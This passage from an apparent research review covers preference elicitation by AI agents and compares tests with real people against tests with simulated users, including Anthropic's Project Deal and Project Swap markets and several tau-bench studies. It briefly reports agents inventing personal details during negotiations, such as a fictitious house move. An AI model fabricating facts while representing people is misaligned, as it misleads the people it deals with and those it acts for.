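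Researchers could settle the question by giving the same models a reading test and a set of interviews with hidden preferences, then comparing the reading scores with the accuracy of the inferred profiles. They would need newer models than those with published results, the latest of which seem to be o3 for MindGames, GPT-5 for the action test, Gemini 3.1 Pro for the word game, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for FANToM. The newer GPT-6 Astra usually asked no questions in the browser tests by Li, Cao and colleagues, so reluctance to ask probably persists.

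## Tests with real people and the limits of simulated ones

In most tests of elicitation, a researcher writes the respondent's preferences and a language model acts them out. In a few recent experiments, agents represented real people. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran among its employees in December 2025.

### A market built on short interviews

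Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers became the instructions for each person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat platform without consulting the people they represented. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

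One agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. The choice matched his taste almost perfectly, but the agent apparently had no record that he owned one, most likely because the interview never covered it. A complete list of his preferences wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because whether someone wants a thing also depends on their circumstances, so the interview needed to ask whether he already had a snowboard.

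Agents also made up details to fill gaps. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent wrote that life had been busy because of a move to a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online.

Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem generous to their colleagues. Items from the aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. An interviewer with ten minutes may therefore get a better sale by asking about prices than about bargaining style. But someone who wants to be liked at work cares about the style itself, which the sale price doesn't measure.

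### Worse deals that people did not notice

Anthropic ran four copies of the market based on the same interviews. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and the employees didn't know which until they had completed a survey.

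People represented by Opus made about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the average price was about $20. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

The employees rated the fairness of deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. They were slightly more satisfied with the deals Opus made, but the difference could be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku. A split that uneven would often occur even if the model made no difference.

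Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent represents someone. A seller who receives $38 for a broken bicycle has no reason to complain if she doesn't know that another agent could have got $65. Average fairness ratings may also hide complaints, because the scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, and opposite complaints would cancel out.

Still, the employees weren't necessarily wrong to rank some Haiku results higher. They were comparing whole collections of purchases and sales, and someone might gladly pay $3 more for a lamp they like better. The price differences show that Haiku was the weaker bargainer, but not how much those differences mattered to the employees. The employees were also volunteers from the company that makes the agents, and may have been unusually forgiving.

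### Checking the agent against a separate ranking

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) measured more directly whether agents had correctly identified what people wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. They chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check the agent's ranking against the person's own.

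The two rankings of ten books agreed on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, where random guessing would average 50%. This is equivalent to a Kendall's tau of about 0.22. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but an agent choosing between two of the books would still pick the one its user liked less almost two times in five.

No agent could be expected to reach 100%, because people who ranked the same ten books twice would probably swap a few of them, especially those they hadn't read.

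Anthropic reports that the agents traded well, and attributes the market's shortfall mostly to what they didn't know about their users. A separate ranking by each user helps to distinguish bad trading from a poor understanding of the user's preferences. Suppose Mara prefers history to crime fiction, but her agent believes the opposite and swaps a history book for a thriller. The trade would look successful in the agent's notes, although it would be a loss by Mara's own ranking. Better bargaining would make the agent more likely to get her the wrong book. If the agent knew her taste but turned down a good offer of a history book, the problem would be its trading.

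Anthropic also reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. Missing information could still explain the market's shortfall, because even a stronger negotiator can only pursue what it believes its user wants.

### What asking adds

The 61% may not be due entirely to the five-minute chat. A model that knows which books are popular might beat random guessing without asking any questions. To measure what the chat added, researchers would need a baseline in which the agent ranks the books for a typical reader without a chat.

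Such guesses can be very good, even on serious subjects. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would want for themselves. The stories varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other details. The researchers weighted the answers of 2,907 Americans to represent the adult population, then gave GPT-5.4 the same choices before publishing the human results, so the model could not have memorised them.

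GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. It also traded income against a longer life, and against hardship at work, at rates within 50% of those estimated for people.

A model can match a person's choices more often than another individual does just by knowing what most people prefer, without knowing that person any better. Suppose 70% of people prefer life A and 30% prefer life B. Two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random person 70% of the time. If it identifies the majority correctly only 90% of the time, it still agrees 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). This example is simpler than the researchers' statistical model, which separates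 the effects of random error from real differences in taste.

A correct guess about what the majority prefers is still wrong for the 30% who prefer B. Abdel Haq and colleagues accept that they cannot establish whether a model can reveal the preferences of specific individuals. An agent planning Mara's evening has to find out what she in particular wants, and asking is most valuable when she differs from most people. The GATE experiment gives a rough idea of how often that happens. Its average entropy of 0.77 bits is equivalent to a 77–23 split, where the best guess without asking would be wrong for almost a quarter of people.

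### How people respond to AI interviewers

Survey researchers have studied for decades how an interviewer's way of asking questions affects people's answers. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the early evidence on AI interviewers that hold spoken conversations. These systems transcribe what the person says, use a language model to choose a reply, and convert that reply to speech.

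AI interviewers can manage long, structured interviews. In a field study by Leybzon and colleagues (2025), an AI interviewer conducted a 123-question survey that took people about half an hour. It could also follow up unclear answers, such as by asking someone who said "liberal" whether they meant "somewhat liberal" or "very liberal". Lang and Eskenazi (2025) found that their interviewer noticed when a number was outside the permitted range.

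These follow-ups are clarifying questions with a known set of answers. It is harder to think of a good question about something the person has only hinted at, and the studies that Tirumala and colleagues review are inconclusive about whether models do this well.

Some evidence suggests that conversation makes people put more effort into their answers. Kim and colleagues (2019) found that people were less likely to pick the easiest acceptable answer when a chatbot questioned them. But fuller answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Rhim and colleagues (2022) found that people disclosed more to a more conversational chatbot and also gave slightly more answers that made them look good. Mara might talk longer about her budget with a friendly agent and still understate how tight it is.

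People may be more open about sensitive subjects with an automated survey than with a human interviewer. Some are also more forthcoming when speaking than when filling in a web form. But people are more likely to round numbers when speaking, so Mara might say "about thirty pounds" when she would have typed 27.

Transcribing speech also introduces errors. Live transcription gets about 10.9% of words wrong on average, compared with about 5% for the best systems when they don't have to work live. At the live rate, a 100-word answer would contain about 11 errors. Most would be harmless, but losing the "not" from "not too quiet" would reverse a preference. Researchers can correct the transcript later from the recording, but the interviewer will have chosen its next question from the uncorrected version.

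Turning speech into text also removes tone of voice. When Mara says, "I'd rather not, but it's fine," her tone might show whether she means it, but the language model receives only the words. The systems in the review were poor at detecting emotion, which makes it harder to judge how strong a preference is.

This evidence is from 2025 or earlier, and newer voice systems may do better. The review is not entirely independent, because three of its four authors work at VKL Research and one of them, Danny Leybzon, led the 123-question study. Most of the research it covers is about surveys, so the review doesn't show whether an agent that interviews someone well would then make good decisions for them.

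### Respondents who are too guarded or too helpful

Testing with real people is slow and expensive, so most researchers simulate them. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent about $10,000 on 909 conversations between people and AI assistants for *SimulatorArena*. Simulating such conversations costs less than 3% as much.

How a simulated respondent behaves depends heavily on its instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' test of vague requests, the respondent reveals a hidden detail only if the agent's question matches it. If a question matches nothing, the respondent gives a randomly chosen reply such as "I haven't decided yet" or "no particular preference". Once revealed, a detail is removed from the hidden list. If the agent later repeated that detail to check that it had understood, these rules would seem to require another evasive reply, whereas most people would say yes.

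The simulated respondent in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) looks up each answer in a written profile. If the answer isn't there, it says "I don't know", on the assumption that the person has no preference. But real people have preferences about far more than any profile could list. If Mara's profile contained only her four priorities, an agent that asked the simulated Mara whether she needed a step-free entrance would learn nothing, even though that might be the most important question to ask the real Mara.

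Other simulated respondents make the agent's task too easy. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated users accepted recommendations unrealistically often and sometimes had access to the item the system was supposed to find. A simulated film fan who knows the target film could mention its director without being asked, and the agent would get credit for finding the film with information it hadn't asked for.

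Designers can guard against such leaks. *Why Bother Me Again?* tells its simulated users to show their preferences only through how they react to the agent, hides their private notes from the agent, and checks each message with fixed rules and a language model. A later audit of the messages found no leaks, but this does not show that the simulated users react as people would.

### The same tasks with people and with simulations

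To find out how much these differences matter, researchers have replaced simulated users with people and kept everything else the same. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 language models, all playing customers on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for airlines and shops. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

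The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful ones. The table shows how GPT-4o's messages as the customer differed from people's.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

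A simulated customer often gave a full name, email address, order number and date in one message, where a person might just ask for help with a return. When problems came up, simulated customers politely tried something else, while some people complained that the situation was ridiculous. But GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear.

The "easy mode" that Zhou and colleagues describe doesn't apply directly to tests of elicitation, because their simulated customers often volunteered everything at once, while respondents in many elicitation tests must not volunteer anything. An agent may therefore look too good in the first kind of test and too bad in the second. Both can overstate how well it interprets answers, since simulated respondents tend to write in full, clear sentences.

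Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, also used τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, with nothing else changed. A difference that large between two agents would normally seem important.

The researchers then chose 18 shopping tasks for people to try, three from each level of success, from 0% to 100%, that the agent had reached in five simulated runs per task. The average simulated success rate was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States it was fairly close, at 45.2%, but the differences were larger at some levels. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had failed in every simulation, and 39.0% of the time on those with a simulated success rate of 60%. Some of the first difference is probably luck, because a task that fails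 five times may well succeed on the sixth attempt. This kind of luck doesn't explain the second difference, though three tasks per level is a very small sample.

Simulated customers also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Seshadri and colleagues found that the gap between simulated and human success, averaged across the difficulty levels, was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. An elicitation agent tested only on simulated respondents could have a similar weakness without its developers noticing.

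The causes of failure also differed. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but 24.5% of those with people, and the customer alone for 40.0% and 62.2%. People misunderstood instructions, left things out or did only part of what they were asked to do. A good agent would catch some of these mistakes by asking questions, but it gets little practice at this with a simulated customer that follows its instructions closely.

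Both studies measured customer service rather than the discovery of preferences. The human participants were also acting out requests that the researchers had given them. They could be naturally vague or impatient, but they had no reason to discover a new preference halfway through the conversation, as someone buying their first hiking boots might.

### Ratings from simulated users

Simulated users often both talk to the agent and rate it. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings with those of people who had used the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human than people did, by more than half the scale. It also overestimated how willing people would be to use the agent again, but rated task completion slightly lower than they did.

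Automatic checks didn't match people's judgement either. Of the conversations τ-bench marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful. Of those it marked as successes, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check may sometimes have been too strict, because it accepts only one outcome when a customer's problem can have more than one valid solution. But people can also be wrong about how well an agent has served them, as Project Deal showed. An elicitation test with real people therefore needs both their opinion of the result and a separate record of what they wanted.

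Detailed user profiles bring simulated ratings closer to human ones. Dou and colleagues had 107 people hold 909 conversations with nine assistants while working on mathematics problems or documents such as emails and blog posts. GPT-4o then simulated each person, with or without a profile of their knowledge, preferences and writing style. With the profile, the correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

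However, the researchers extracted each profile from the same person's real conversation. A company testing a new agent wouldn't have those conversations, so its simulated users would probably be less accurate. The correlations also compare averages for groups of conversations, which are easier to predict than one person's rating. When two people worked on the same kind of document with the same assistant, their ratings of their conversations differed by more than one point out of ten in 41.9% of cases.

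### Does the ranking of models change?

A simulation that raises every agent's score by 10 points would still show which agent is best. The two τ-bench studies can't establish whether simulated users raise all agents' scores equally, because each study relied on one main agent to compare simulated users with real people.

*EIBench* (2026) offers more direct evidence from a different task, in which models try to help someone manage their emotions. It ranked models using two simulated users, played by Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and again using people. The ranking from people had a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from Qwen3-Max and 0.70 with the one from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

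The overall order was therefore similar for real and simulated users, but some models' ranks changed a lot. Two rose from the middle of both simulated rankings to first and second place with people, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 fell several places. People seemed to like phrases such as "let's figure this out together" more than the simulated users did.

The two simulated rankings agreed with each other more closely (0.93) than either did with people. Testing with several simulated respondents can show that a result doesn't depend on one model, but the respondents may all miss the same things.

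Each simulated user in *EIBench* also gave a higher score to the model that played it, so the researchers excluded those scores from the correlations. This is another reason for caution about DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead in GroupTravelBench, where a DeepSeek model also played the travellers. The bias may be smaller there because the test scores the agent's written profiles instead of asking the travellers for ratings. Rerunning it with travellers from another model family would be an easy check.

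### Making simulated people more realistic

Using a stronger model isn't enough to make a simulated person realistic. In Zhou and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest overall to behaving like real customers, scoring 76.0 out of 100 to GPT-5's 72.4. People compared with one another scored 92.7. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B were not much better than the far smaller Qwen3-8B at imitating how specific people would reply.

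Better instructions don't reliably help either. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite narrowed the gap for some groups. When Zhou and colleagues based GPT-5 mini's instructions on how people had behaved, some habits became more realistic, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. That trial covered only 50 tasks.

Another way to simulate users is to train a model on what real users write. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues found that assistants performed substantially worse with simulated users trained this way. The lower scores are not necessarily more accurate, since an agent can do badly either because the simulated user is realistically difficult or because the model playing the user can't keep to that role. One model trained on real users' writing, UserLM-8B, scored only 62.0 for realism in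 Zhou and colleagues' test and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

Training may be more useful for ratings. The trained models in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) matched the human ratings from Dou and colleagues' conversations better than models given only instructions, regardless of model size.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents' ranking holds. Project Swap's design is another way to combine simulation with human testing. The employees chatted and ranked their ten books once, and Anthropic could then rerun the trading with different agents and compare each result with what the employees had said they wanted. This works well for testing how agents trade, but testing a new way of asking questions would still require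 new conversations with people.
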